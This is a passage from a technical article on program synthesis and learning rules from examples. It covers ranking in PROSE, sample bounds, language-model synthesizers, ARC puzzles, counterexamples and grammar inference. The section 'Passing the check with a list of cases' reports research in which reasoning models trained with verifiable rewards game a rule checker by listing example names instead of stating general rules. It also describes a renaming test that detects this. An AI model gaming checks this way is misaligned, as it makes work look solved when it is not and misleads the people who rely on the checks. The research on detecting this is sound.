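Flash Fill led to a series of similar tools, which Microsoft combined in a software library called PROSE. Its engineers wrote the ranking by hand, favouring short programs and operations that users often need. The ranking failed on a very easy task, in which a user put "Dr." in front of "Rebecca" and PROSE turned the next name, "Oliver", into "Do. Oliver". PROSE had taken the "r" in "Dr." from the first letter of "Rebecca". Because the ranking penalised fixed text and favoured programs that copy the beginning of the input, it placed this program above the one that adds "Dr." to every name.

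A ranking that Ellis and Gulwani trained on the structure of programs made the same mistake, so they added features that describe what a program does when it runs. One feature records whether the program copies overlapping parts of the input, as the faulty program does when it takes the "R" and then the whole name. People seldom want this, and penalising it was enough to correct the error.

Other features describe the outputs. A spreadsheet column usually contains many inputs for which the user has not given an output, and the synthesizer can run each candidate program on all of them. In one task, the user adds a missing bracket to turn "[CPT-00350" into "[CPT-00350]". PROSE overgeneralised by choosing a program that adds a bracket to every cell, which turned "[CPT-115]", already correct, into "[CPT-115]]". The new ranking checks whether one pattern describes all the outputs, such as "[CPT-"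 followed by digits and one bracket, and ranks programs lower if their outputs include an outlier. It also uses common categories such as names and places. When the user wanted first names, PROSE reduced "Cheryl J. Adams and Binnie Phillips" to "Cheryl J. Adams and Binnie", while the new ranking led to "Cheryl".

To combine the features, the system first lists up to 1,000 consistent programs in the order of a simple hand-written score. Each program p has a list of feature values φ(p), and θ is a list of weights. The probability of a set of outputs Y for the whole column is proportional to

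Σ exp(θ · φ(p)),

where the sum runs over the listed programs that produce Y. The system returns the most probable outputs, so several fairly good programs that agree can outvote a single better one. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the expected number of past tasks with correct outputs. It needs the correct outputs for those tasks, but nobody has to write the correct programs.

Ellis and Gulwani tested the method on 447 string tasks and 488 tasks of extracting text from files. A task counts as correct only if every output is right:

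| Ranking | Strings, training tasks | Strings, new tasks | Extraction, training tasks | Extraction, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.7% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| PROSE, written by hand | 76.4% | – | 65.8% | – |
| Learned from program structure | 77.9% | 57.9% | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Learned from outputs | 68.2% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 68.2% |
| Learned from all features | 88.4% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 69.2% |

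PROSE's engineers had tuned it on these tasks, so it has no figures for new ones. The full learned ranking still beat PROSE on tasks that were not in the ranking's training data, by seven points on strings and by about three on extraction, where the margin of error is two points.

A learned preference can overfit too. The ranking based on program structure lost 20 points on new string tasks, while the one based on outputs lost less than two.

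The experiment tests the ranking rather than the search, because Ellis and Gulwani gave each task more examples until a correct program appeared among the 1,000 candidates, although one example was enough for all the extraction tasks and 91% of the string tasks. The gain also depends on what users typically want. Someone who wanted an extra bracket in every cell would probably get the wrong program from the new ranking and the right one from the old.

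### How many examples would replace a ranking

In *SynGuar*, Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021) used the theory of probably approximately correct learning to work out how many examples a synthesizer needs if it has no useful ranking and may return any program that fits them. The same theory gave the number of examples for the rectangle.

Suppose a program is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The probability that it fits *m* random examples is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If the hypothesis space H contains |H| programs, the probability that at least one program this bad fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is less than δ if

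m > (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

At first this is useless for many languages, because |H| is enormous or infinite. SynGuar therefore counts the programs that remain after each example and applies the formula to that count. PROSE makes the counting easy because it stores the consistent programs in a compact graph. SynGuar adds the counts for alternatives in the graph and multiplies the counts for parts that are combined into one program.

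In the paper's main example, the task is to put commas between the first four words of a string. With an error of at most 5% and 98% confidence, the numbers develop like this:

| Examples seen | Programs that still fit | Further examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁴² | 2,018 |
| 4 | 304,128 | 331 |
| 8 | 144 | 178 |
| 12 | 18 | 137 |

SynGuar stops counting after 12 examples, requests 137 new ones, for a total of 149, and returns any program that fits them all. After two examples, the synthesizer returned a program that takes the first two characters as the first word, because both strings had a separator as their third character. It was still overfitting after nine examples.

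Wang and colleagues ran this on 16 string tasks with PROSE and on 59 tasks from a synthesis competition with a second synthesizer. "Correct" here means equivalent to the intended program, which is stricter than the 5% guarantee:

| Synthesizer | Average number of examples | Correct runs | Correct runs with 4 random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 197 | 481 of 512 (94%) | 176 of 512 (34%) |
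| Second synthesizer | 357 | 159 of 177 (90%) | 121 of 177 (68%) |

Synthesizers often work from two to four examples, so the guarantee requires roughly 50 to 180 times as many. Four examples may still be enough, because the formula gives a sufficient number and allows for the worst choice among the remaining programs. It also doesn't assume that the language can express the intended program, so even if only one program were left, it would require 79 more examples to check it. Still, the formula shows that when a synthesizer succeeds with four examples, much of its success comes from its preferences.

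Few spreadsheet users would type 197 outputs by hand, so the method suits cases where a machine can supply them, such as reconstructing an existing program that can be run but not read. The guarantee also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the examples. Wang and colleagues used random strings of letters, digits and punctuation, and a program that is right on 95% of those might do worse on a column of names.

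The guarantee also does not protect against overgeneral rules when every example is positive, because the rule "linked lists" satisfies it with zero error on sorted lists.

### Language models as synthesizers

A language model trained on code can propose programs in a general-purpose language such as Python, so designers no longer need a small special language. The usual method is to put the examples in the prompt, sample many programs, run each one, discard those that fail an example and return one of the rest. The model's preference is how often it writes each program. If it writes "return the last number" 50 times and the correct program twice, and both fit the examples, a random choice among the samples will usually be wrong.

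In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) found that the language models of the time did poorly at inferring programs from examples without further training. To improve performance, they started with a few dozen to 200 solved problems and had a language model write many similar programs and inputs. They ran the programs to get the outputs, then fine-tuned a code model, DeepSeekCoder, to recover each program from its inputs and outputs.

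On text-editing tasks from PROSE's public benchmark, the fine-tuned model with 33 billion parameters gave the right answer on every held-out test for 82% of problems, compared with 33% for Flash Fill. At least one of the model's sampled programs was correct for 88% of problems, so for 6% the model wrote a correct program but the system returned a wrong one that also fitted the examples. The system may also have returned wrong programs that fitted the examples for some of the remaining 12%, where no sampled program was correct.

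The general-purpose language also lets the model use world knowledge. Given "NY" with "New York", "CA" with "California" and "AK" with "Alaska", it wrote a program containing a table of states, although the three examples don't determine the name of any other state.

Li and Ellis also tested whether this learned preference is simply a preference for short programs, and it does not seem to be. Program length was a poor predictor of how many samples a problem needed. The probability that the fine-tuned model assigned to the program after seeing the examples was a much better predictor, which suggests that the model uses the examples rather than just guessing common programs. The model still almost never succeeded on the first attempt, and needed tens or hundreds of samples.

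Performance depended on the training problems. A smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 76% of the text-editing problems after training on others from the same collection, but only 59% after training on an easier collection. Li and Ellis then let models attempt problems from the collection they had not been trained on, and added the solved ones to the training data. This raised accuracy by about ten points or more in all three areas they tried, and roughly tripled the number of problems solved in one of them, programs that draw pictures. The models still failed on problems unlike any they could already solve, even though a model trained on problems similar to these could solve them.

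### Right answers from unintended rules

Models have improved greatly since then, and much of the newer evidence comes from grid puzzles. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. The score counts correct output grids. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported, in *Claude Opus 5*, a verified score of 97.5% for that model, which leaves little room for improvement by this measure.

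A correct grid does not show which rule produced it, so Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the rule as well as the grid in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles with 480 test grids, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The models received each grid as a table of digits, with one digit for each colour. The researchers then sorted the stated rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted all the demonstrations in some other way, and those that did not fit the demonstrations.

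In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for the colour, and removed the first two. This fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took the values that occurred least often and returned the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule has nothing to do with the middle, but it fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test.

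The table covers the setting in which the models could also run Python code. People saw the puzzles as pictures.

| Solver | Correct grids | Of these, intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that does not fit | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
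| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify almost a fifth of people's rules. Excluding those rules raises the figure to about 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, close to o3's, but there is no particular reason to expect this.

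In 52% of the cases where o3 got the grid wrong, its rule fitted every demonstration but was not the intended one. Across all 480 test grids, o3 gave such a rule for 137, and 76 of those grids were correct, so an unintended rule passed a single test slightly more than half the time.

Many of these rules relied on the digits. In one puzzle, the odd colour out had a higher number than the main colour in both demonstrations, and o3 based its rule on "the largest colour". The colours are numbered arbitrarily, so someone looking at a picture could not have made this mistake. In a preliminary test on the public evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@". The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell substantially in both runs on both sets. Beger and colleagues suggest that training on such puzzles has fitted the model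 to the usual digits.

When the models saw pictures instead, the mismatch reversed. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but produced only 29.2% of them correctly, largely because it misread the images. Counting correct answers therefore underestimated its grasp of the rules with pictures, after overestimating it in the other format.

This evidence assumes that the models used the rules they stated. o3's rule described its own grid in 98% of the classifiable text cases, which makes the rules a reasonable guide but does not prove that they produced the grids. Grading the rules also takes judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of a sample of 192. In a smaller test with three runs per puzzle, a model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases, so a single rule is a poor guide to how a model will approach that puzzle next time. All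 three models are well behind current ones, and Beger and colleagues did not grade the rules of newer models.

Testing a rule on more inputs can also expose it as unintended, without anyone having to read it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator for ConceptARC-style puzzles and used it to make 1,600 new ones, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. They checked by hand that the demonstrations determined the rule, and had to correct 6.2% of the puzzles, some because the demonstrations were ambiguous.

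Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight openly available reasoning models tested, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of a puzzle's ten test grids on 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23.2%. If each puzzle had only one test grid, many of the partly solved puzzles would have counted as fully solved.

A model can infer the right rule and still fail a puzzle. If it inferred every rule correctly but made random errors in one grid in ten, it would complete all ten grids on only 35% of the puzzles. The results therefore show that one correct grid is weak evidence that a model inferred the intended rule, but they don't measure how often the models did so. Mondorf and colleagues left out proprietary models so that others could reproduce their results, and the best proprietary models might do better.

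They also trained a small model, with 18 million parameters, on the new puzzles alone. It solved all ten test grids on 2% of the puzzles when given three demonstrations per puzzle, and on 58.3% when given 24. The second score is well above that of every reasoning model, although those had only three demonstrations. Extra demonstrations rule out more of the accidental patterns, but they also gave the small model eight times as much training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from resolving ambiguity.

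In interactive tasks, too, the ability to state a rule is only loosely correlated with the ability to act on it. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested rule induction in text games. Across 48 combinations of model and task, models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. Some models may have succeeded by retrieving examples they had already seen, without inducing a rule.

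### Passing the check with a list of cases

Developers now train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of each answer decides the reward. If the task is to find a rule and the check only runs the rule on the supplied examples, every rule that fits those examples earns the same reward, including one that just lists them.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found models doing this. Their tasks describe a set of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and ask for a short logic program that picks out the eastbound ones. In a tiny version, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. Both of these answers pass the check:

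```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

eastbound(train0).
```

The first is a rule about red cars. The second is shorter, but it only names the one eastbound train and would reject every new train, so it does not generalise at all. Popper's ban on clauses without conditions would exclude it. However, some models wrote the list as a rule with conditions, for instance by making a train eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars, and the ban does not cover this version.

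Helff and colleagues detect the lists by giving every train and car a new name and running the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one.

The models trained with verifiable rewards (OpenAI's GPT-5 family and the open model Olmo 3) produced such shortcuts, but those trained without them (GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral) produced none. In total, the models produced 40 shortcuts on the benchmark's ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that the model may use some of the additional computation to find ways past the check.

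The two groups of models differ in more than their training, so the comparison alone can't establish the cause. Helff and colleagues provide better evidence with a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same base model with the same procedure, but rewarded one with the ordinary check and the other with the renamed one. In the first copy, a gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept growing, while in the second it stayed near zero. So the ordinary check can teach a model to list cases, at least in this type of puzzle.

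The renaming test separates lists of names from general rules, but it can't identify the intended rule among the general ones. In the tiny example, "a train is eastbound if it has no blue car" also fits both trains, and still fits them however the names are changed. It would classify a train with only green cars as eastbound, while the rule about red cars would not. To choose between the two rules, the checker needs the correct label for such a train.

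## Counterexamples and how to obtain them

A westbound train with only green cars would rule out "no blue car", but it might leave other overgeneral rules in place. To exclude them all, the negative examples have to include at least one case for every broader rule that the learner might prefer to the intended one. The broader rule must accept that case and the intended rule must reject it. Yang and Sergey write the condition like this:

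∀P′ ⊂ P, ∃e⁻ ∈ Neg such that P′(e⁻) and not P(e⁻)

P is the intended rule, Neg is the set of negative examples, and P′ is any rule that has only some of P's conditions. (The subset sign has to refer to conditions here. If it referred to the cases that each rule accepts, nothing could satisfy the formula, because P′ would accept only cases that P also accepts.)

Anyone who knows the intended rule can check a positive example, which only has to satisfy that rule. Checking whether a set of negative examples is good enough also requires knowing which wrong rules the learner might produce.

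### Three ways to get a balanced tree wrong

Yang and Sergey illustrate the difficulty with balanced binary trees, in which the heights of the two subtrees differ by at most one at every node. A good set of negative examples needs trees that are too tall on the left, trees that are too tall on the right, and trees whose imbalance is further down. Otherwise the learner may learn only that the left subtree is at most one level taller than the right, a condition that would accept trees that are too tall on the right.

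The table shows how three overgeneral rules classify three unbalanced trees:

| Unbalanced tree | Left at most one taller, at every node | Right at most one taller, at every node | Both conditions, but only at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nodes in a chain to the right | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Three nodes in a chain to the left | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| A root with two subtrees, each a chain of three nodes to the right | accepts | rejects | accepts |

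"Accepts" means that labelling the tree as negative eliminates the rule. The last two trees together eliminate all three rules. No single tree could do so, because any tree that satisfies both of the first two rules is balanced.

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) shows that finding the smallest sufficient set of negative examples is at least as hard as the set cover problem, for which no efficient general method is known. The smallest set may also be large. If a hundred broader rules each accept just one extra case, different for each rule, the learner needs a hundred negative examples. Arbital's burrito-maker has this problem if it needs a separate example for every poison.

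### Near misses

Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), introduced the near miss as a way to teach a program concepts such as "arch". MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15* goes through the example. The teacher first shows an arch, in which two upright blocks support a third. The teacher then shows a near miss, the same blocks without the support, and says that it is not an arch. Support is the only difference, so the learner marks it as required. In the next near miss, the uprights touch each other, and the learner marks touching as forbidden.

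The learner can draw a definite conclusion from each example because only one feature can explain why it is negative. If a negative example lacked both the support and the gap, the learner could conclude only that at least one of them matters. The unordered list 3, 1, 12, 2, 7, which a participant used to teach "ascending order", had this weakness.

A help file from the University of Edinburgh describes a program that tracks the narrowest and broadest descriptions of an arch, much as Mitchell did for the water sport. It prompts for more arches and near misses until the two descriptions match. The method depends on a teacher who knows which features matter and can tell which ones the program has not yet learned.

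### Where to look for a counterexample

Without such a teacher, someone has to test the learner's rule, and the choice of tests determines which errors can be found. Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, from *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960), is the classic demonstration. Wason told participants that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce the rule once they were confident of it.

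The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Many participants guessed something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two", and tested it with triples such as 8, 10, 12. The answer was always yes. Only six of the 29 participants announced the correct rule without first announcing a wrong one.

Psychologists often took this as evidence that people try to confirm their beliefs instead of testing them. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the problem was how the guess related to the rule. Every triple that goes up by two is increasing, so no triple that fits the guess could have refuted it. To refute it, a participant had to try a triple that doesn't fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 3.

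To refute an overgeneral guess, the participant has to test an example that the guess accepts. Suppose the rule is "numbers that go up by two" and the participant guesses "increasing numbers". Testing 3, 2, 1 is useless, because the guess and the rule both reject any triple that isn't increasing. Testing 1, 2, 3 refutes the guess, which accepts that triple although the rule rejects it.

Klayman and Ha also pointed out that testing cases the guess accepts often makes sense when the intended rule accepts few cases. Suppose the guess and the intended rule each accept 1% of all cases, and each accepts half of the cases the other accepts. A random case that the guess accepts then has a 50% chance of refuting it, compared with about 0.5% for a random case that the guess rejects.

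To find out whether a synthesizer has overgeneralised, one should look at what its rule accepts, not just try more cases that the intended rule accepts.

### Asking a verifier

If someone has specified precisely what the program should do, a verifier can search for counterexamples automatically. The synthesizer adds each counterexample to its examples and proposes a new rule. Researchers call this method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, and the invariant-finding tools that Padhi and colleagues tested use it.

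The verifier only has to find a counterexample to the current rule, so nobody has to foresee all the wrong ones. If the hypothesis space is finite and contains a correct rule, the loop must eventually reach one, but in an infinite space the loop may never end.

Jha and Seshia asked in their earlier paper whether better counterexamples would let a synthesizer learn more. In their example, the intended rule accepts points with whole-number coordinates if *x* and *y* are both between −1 and 1, and the hypothesis space contains all rectangles. Suppose the synthesizer is given (0,0) as a positive example and always proposes the largest rectangle that fits, starting with the whole plane. If the verifier always returns the counterexample nearest to (0,0), it might first return (0,2), which shows that *y* can be at most 1. The points (0,−2), (2,0) and (−2,0) then fix the other three sides. A verifier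 that can return any counterexample might begin with (0,1000), which shows only that *y* must be below 1,000.

Jha and Seshia prove that providing the smallest counterexamples does not make more classes of rules learnable, because a synthesizer with an ordinary verifier can find the smallest counterexample itself. It goes through the cases that its proposed rule accepts, from the smallest up, and for each one asks the verifier about a rule that accepts only that case. The first case whose rule the verifier rejects is the smallest counterexample. This can take a great many queries, so the result is about what a synthesizer can eventually learn, not how fast.

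Restricting which counterexamples the verifier reports can reduce what a synthesizer can learn. Engineers often simulate a system only for as long as its longest known correct run, and the 2015 paper models this with a verifier that reports only counterexamples smaller than some positive example already seen. If the intended rule is "numbers up to 5" and the synthesizer proposes "numbers up to 10", the wrong cases, 6 to 10, are all larger than any positive example, so the verifier never reports them. A fixed limit on counterexample size also reduces what a synthesizer can learn.

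The one exception is a synthesizer with limited memory, which can learn some classes with a verifier restricted by the positive examples that it cannot learn with an ordinary verifier. The synthesizer can infer from the restricted verifier's answers how large the positive examples have been, which it may have had to forget.

Jha and Seshia note that the method originally took its specification from a correct reference program. A spreadsheet user does not have such a program.

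### Asking the user

A user without a specification can still judge individual cases. In the approach that Jha and Seshia describe, the synthesizer takes a rule that fits the examples and looks for a second rule that also fits. It then finds an input on which the two disagree, called a distinguishing input, and asks for the correct answer. For "sort" and "reverse", the question might be what the output for [1,3,2] should be. For "sorted lists" and "linked lists", it might be whether 2, 1, 3 is acceptable. Each answer rules out at least one of the two, and the process continues until one rule remains. (If it is possible to check this last rule against a specification, one check is enough. Researchers have used the approach to work out what disguised malware does, where checking every candidate would be too expensive.)

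A well-chosen question can eliminate many rules at once. Wang and colleagues' formula required 331 more random examples when 304,128 programs still fitted. If each question had two possible answers and halved the number of remaining programs, 19 questions would be enough to identify one program. This comparison slightly favours questions, because it assumes that the language contains the intended program, an assumption the formula does not make.

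There may be no question that divides the candidates evenly. If each candidate rejects only one case, and no two reject the same one, asking about a case eliminates only one candidate unless the intended rule rejects that case. The questions also distinguish only between rules that the synthesizer can express. If the intended rule is not among them, the user may answer every question correctly and still get a wrong program.

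### Corrections that people have already made

Sometimes the negative examples already exist. *Synthesizing Code Quality Rules from Examples* (Garg and Sengamedu, 2022) describes RhoSynth, a tool that learns rules that flag common mistakes in Java code. When developers fix a mistake, the rule should flag the code before the change but not the code after it. The two versions often differ in little except the fix, so the fixed code is close to a near miss.

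One rule is about database queries. A program that runs a query gets a cursor for stepping through the results, and calls `moveToFirst` to go to the first one. This call returns `false` if there are no results, and a program that doesn't check the return value may crash. In the training examples, developers fixed the mistake by adding this check, so RhoSynth learned to flag any code that calls `moveToFirst` without checking the return value.

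This rule was too broad and flagged correct code that checked for an empty result in another way, by calling `getCount` or `isAfterLast`. All the corrected code in the training examples used the same kind of check, so none of it could expose the error. The researchers found the false alarms by running the rule on other code. They gave these to RhoSynth as new negative examples, and it added exceptions for the two alternative checks. Refining rules this way raised the precision of some by as much as 68%.

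Amazon has used more than 30 of these rules in its code-review service. According to developers' feedback during live reviews, more than 75% of the rules' warnings were justified. This share, called precision, accounts for false alarms but not for mistakes that a rule misses, so it measures overgeneralisation but not undergeneralisation. Because missed mistakes are harder to find, Garg and Sengamedu did not use them to refine the rules.

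### Treating everything else as false

An easier way to get negative examples is to assume that the rule rejects any case the user did not list. Database researchers call this the closed-world assumption. It is safe for a complete timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run. Output completeness, the assumption Mooney and Califf made about verbs, is a limited version that covers only the inputs in the training set.

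If the list of positive examples is incomplete, assuming that every unlisted case is negative mislabels some positive cases. Suppose the possible cases are the 24 lists of three different numbers from 1 to 4, and the intended rule accepts the four that are sorted. The user shows two of these, [1, 2, 3] and [1, 3, 4]. The learner labels the other 22 lists as negative, including [1, 2, 4] and [2, 3, 4], which are also sorted. The intended rule is now inconsistent with the examples, so a learner that requires consistency has to reject it and look for a rule that covers only the two lists it was given.

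A learner that tolerates errors does better. The intended rule, "sorted lists", now makes two apparent mistakes and "linked lists" makes 22. Popper's score adds a rule's size to its mistakes, and the lower score wins, so the intended rule beats "linked lists" by 11 to 30. But the intended rule makes more apparent mistakes as the number of unlisted sorted lists grows, while a rule that only describes the two examples never makes any.

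### Letting the learner generate its own negative examples

*Self-Supervised Inductive Logic Programming* (Patsantzis, 2026) presents a more selective version of this idea. Poker, a synthesizer for logic programs, assumes that an unlabelled case is negative until that assumption leads to a contradiction.

In the main example, the intended rule accepts a number of ones followed by the same number of zeros, written 1ⁿ0ⁿ. The user supplies three positive examples, 10, 1100 and 111000, and some unlabelled strings. Poker's vocabulary is only "one", "zero" and "empty", plus general templates for clauses. Together, these can express any context-free grammar for strings of ones and zeros (these grammars can describe nested structures like matching brackets). Many rules therefore fit the three examples, including one that accepts any string.

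Poker first builds a collection of programs that cover the positive examples, and can run them to generate more unlabelled strings. It then takes the unlabelled strings one at a time, tentatively labels each one negative, and removes every program that accepts it. If the remaining programs still cover all the positive examples, the string keeps its negative label and the programs stay removed. Otherwise, Poker restores the programs and labels the string positive.

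Suppose the collection contains three programs:

- A accepts ones followed by equally many zeros.
- B accepts ones followed by at most as many zeros.
- C accepts every string.

Poker first assumes that the string 110 is negative. This removes B and C, but A still covers the three positive examples, so 110 stays negative. The next string, 11110000, must be positive, because removing every program that accepts it would remove A and leave nothing to cover the positive examples. Poker learned the intended rule, which accepts 10 and any string made by putting a one before an accepted string and a zero after it.

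Patsantzis compared Poker with Louise, a synthesizer that uses the same inference engine but does not generate examples. Both systems learned six languages of ones and zeros, including palindromes and balanced brackets (with the digits standing for the brackets). Without generated examples, Poker accepted both valid and invalid test strings. As the number of generated examples grew, it came to reject the invalid strings while still accepting the valid ones. Louise overgeneralised on all six languages. On four grammars that draw fractals, Poker's output became more accurate with more generated examples, while Louise's became less accurate with more positive examples.

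Louise had no negative examples, so the comparison confirms that a learner with such general templates needs them. It doesn't show that Poker's negative examples are better than those from another source, or that Poker would outperform a learner such as Sippy that looks for the narrowest rule. All the tests were on grammars, and Patsantzis designed the templates by hand.

The paper also offers a proof that Poker becomes more likely to return a correct program as the number of unlabelled examples increases. But the proof covers only the case where an unlabelled string really is negative. Suppose the collection also contains a program D that accepts only the three strings the user gave. If 11110000 comes first, Poker assumes it is negative and removes A, B and C. D still accepts the positive examples, so Poker finds no contradiction. Poker has now mislabelled a valid string and discarded the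 correct program. A limit on program length may keep D out of the collection, but the proof does not rely on one.

Poker's negative examples contain no new information about what the user wants. A string stays negative if Poker can discard every program that accepts it and still accept the positive examples with the programs that remain, so the method is another way to prefer narrow rules. If the user had wanted program B and given the same three examples, Poker would still have rejected 110. The user could correct this by adding 110 as a positive example.

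### Asking a program what it accepts

The learner can do better if it has a source of correct labels. For example, many programs accept only inputs in a particular format, and software testers want a grammar of that format so they can generate valid test inputs. The learner can label any string by running the program on it and seeing whether the program accepts it.

In *Synthesizing Program Input Grammars*, Bastani, Sharma and colleagues (2017) built GLADE to learn a program's input grammar from examples, because earlier methods were very slow and overgeneralised severely. GLADE starts from a few valid inputs and proposes ways to generalise them. Before adopting a proposal, it generates new inputs that the broader grammar would allow and runs the program on them.

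Given a calculator program and the valid input "(1)", a learner of this kind might propose that the part inside the brackets can repeat any number of times, including zero, and test "(11)" and "()". The calculator accepts the first but rejects the second, so the learner tries a narrower rule that requires at least one digit. The rejected input is a near miss that the learner generated itself. GLADE looks for repetitions and alternatives in this way, and then for recursive structures such as brackets within brackets.

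A few successful tests do not prove that a proposal is right. If the calculator accepts at most ten digits, "(1)" and "(11)" both pass, and the learner wrongly concludes that any number of digits is allowed. The program would expose this error by rejecting an eleven-digit number, but the learner has to generate that test. *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing* (2025) explains that the teacher in Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, besides labelling strings, can check whether the learner's whole grammar is correct and provide a counterexample if it isn't. L\* learns regular languages, which are simpler than context-free ones. Angluin and a colleague later showed that learning context-free grammars from a program's answers alone is computationally infeasible in general, so practical tools rely on heuristics.

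*Synthesizing Program Input Grammars* (2016), an earlier version of the GLADE paper, reports that GLADE substantially outperformed L\* and another standard algorithm. When testers could use only valid inputs, GLADE's grammars helped them reach up to six times as many new lines of code as two baseline methods did.

In *Synthesizing Input Grammars*, Bendrissou, Gopinath and Zeller (2022) reimplemented GLADE from scratch and found that the original accuracy scores were too high and that some were based on the wrong language. These F1 scores combine the share of the grammar's strings that the program accepts with the share of valid inputs that the grammar covers. An overgeneral grammar does badly on the first measure and an undergeneral one on the second. On several real formats, GLADE, which was built to avoid overgeneralisation, hardly generalised at all and produced grammars that used megabytes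 to list individual inputs.

Newer tools keep the basic idea but build the grammar differently. *Incremental Context-free Grammar Inference in Black Box Settings* (2024) introduced Kedavra, which starts with the simplest structures and works up to more complex ones. NatGI, from *Black-box Context-free Grammar Inference for Readable & Natural Grammars* (2025), groups parts of a sample program into possible units and checks each grouping with the parser, which accepts or rejects inputs. The paper describes NatGI as the first tool of this kind to scale to larger languages. In *How Good are Input Grammar Miners?* (2026), Bettscheider and Zeller still found room for improvement.

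*Toward Inferring Accurate Context-free Grammars for Big Languages in a Black-box Setting* (2026) cites several studies in which language models had limited success at learning such grammars from sample programs. It also describes tools that read the parser's source code. One of them, Stalagmite, can work out a grammar from the code of certain parsers, so it depends less on sample inputs. These tools need access to that code, which does not exist when a user has a rule in mind but has not written it down.

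## Learning what an instruction demands from demonstrations

People often explain what they want by giving an instruction and showing someone how to carry it out. A system trained on such demonstrations learns a policy, which is a procedure for choosing what to do given an instruction and the current situation. The policy corresponds to a synthesizer's rule, and each demonstration is a positive example of it.

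An ordinary set of demonstrations contains no wrong responses labelled as wrong, so the system may accept results that the user would reject. It may also contain no scenes in which the same instruction requires a different action, so the system can learn to connect the instruction with one particular movement.

### An invented command language

Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, taught 30 people a language of made-up words. To carry out a command, a participant laid out a row of coloured circles. Four of the words each stand for one colour, including "dax" for red, "wif" for green and "lug" for blue. The other three act on the words around them:

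| Word | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fep | repeats the colour before it three times | "dax fep" is red, red, red |
| blicket | puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green |
| kiki | swaps what comes before it with what comes after it | "dax kiki lug" is blue, red |

Participants first saw two demonstrations of each of these three words. Demonstrations like those in the table don't determine what "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means. If "kiki" applies to the whole command, it puts "lug" before "wif blicket dax", and the answer is blue, green, red, green. If "dax kiki lug" is grouped together as the second part of the "blicket" phrase, the answer is green, blue, red, green.

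Lake and colleagues intended the first reading and gave participants further demonstrations that settled the order. One demonstration of this command would be enough, because each command has only one correct output, as with "sort" and "reverse".

Participants got 84.3% of new commands right in the stages that taught one function word at a time, and 76.0% in the stage that combined them. On the longest, with six words and six circles, they got 72.5% right. These figures exclude people who missed attention checks or did not pass the study phase. With them included, overall accuracy was 72.0%. The recurrent neural networks that Lake and colleagues trained on the same 14 demonstrations never got more than 2.5% of the new commands right.

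About a quarter of people's errors came from treating every word as exactly one circle. To study such preferences directly, Lake and colleagues ran a second experiment with questions that had no single right answer. In one, "dax" meant red, and participants had to guess the meaning of "zup" using only red and blue. Twenty of 22 chose something other than plain red. The demonstration of "dax" did not rule out "zup" also meaning red, so these people were using a positive example of one word as a negative example for another. Lake and colleagues suggest that this habit lets learners quickly rule out absurd languages in which every word means the same thing. People relied on it less when they had more colours to choose from or saw examples that contradicted it.

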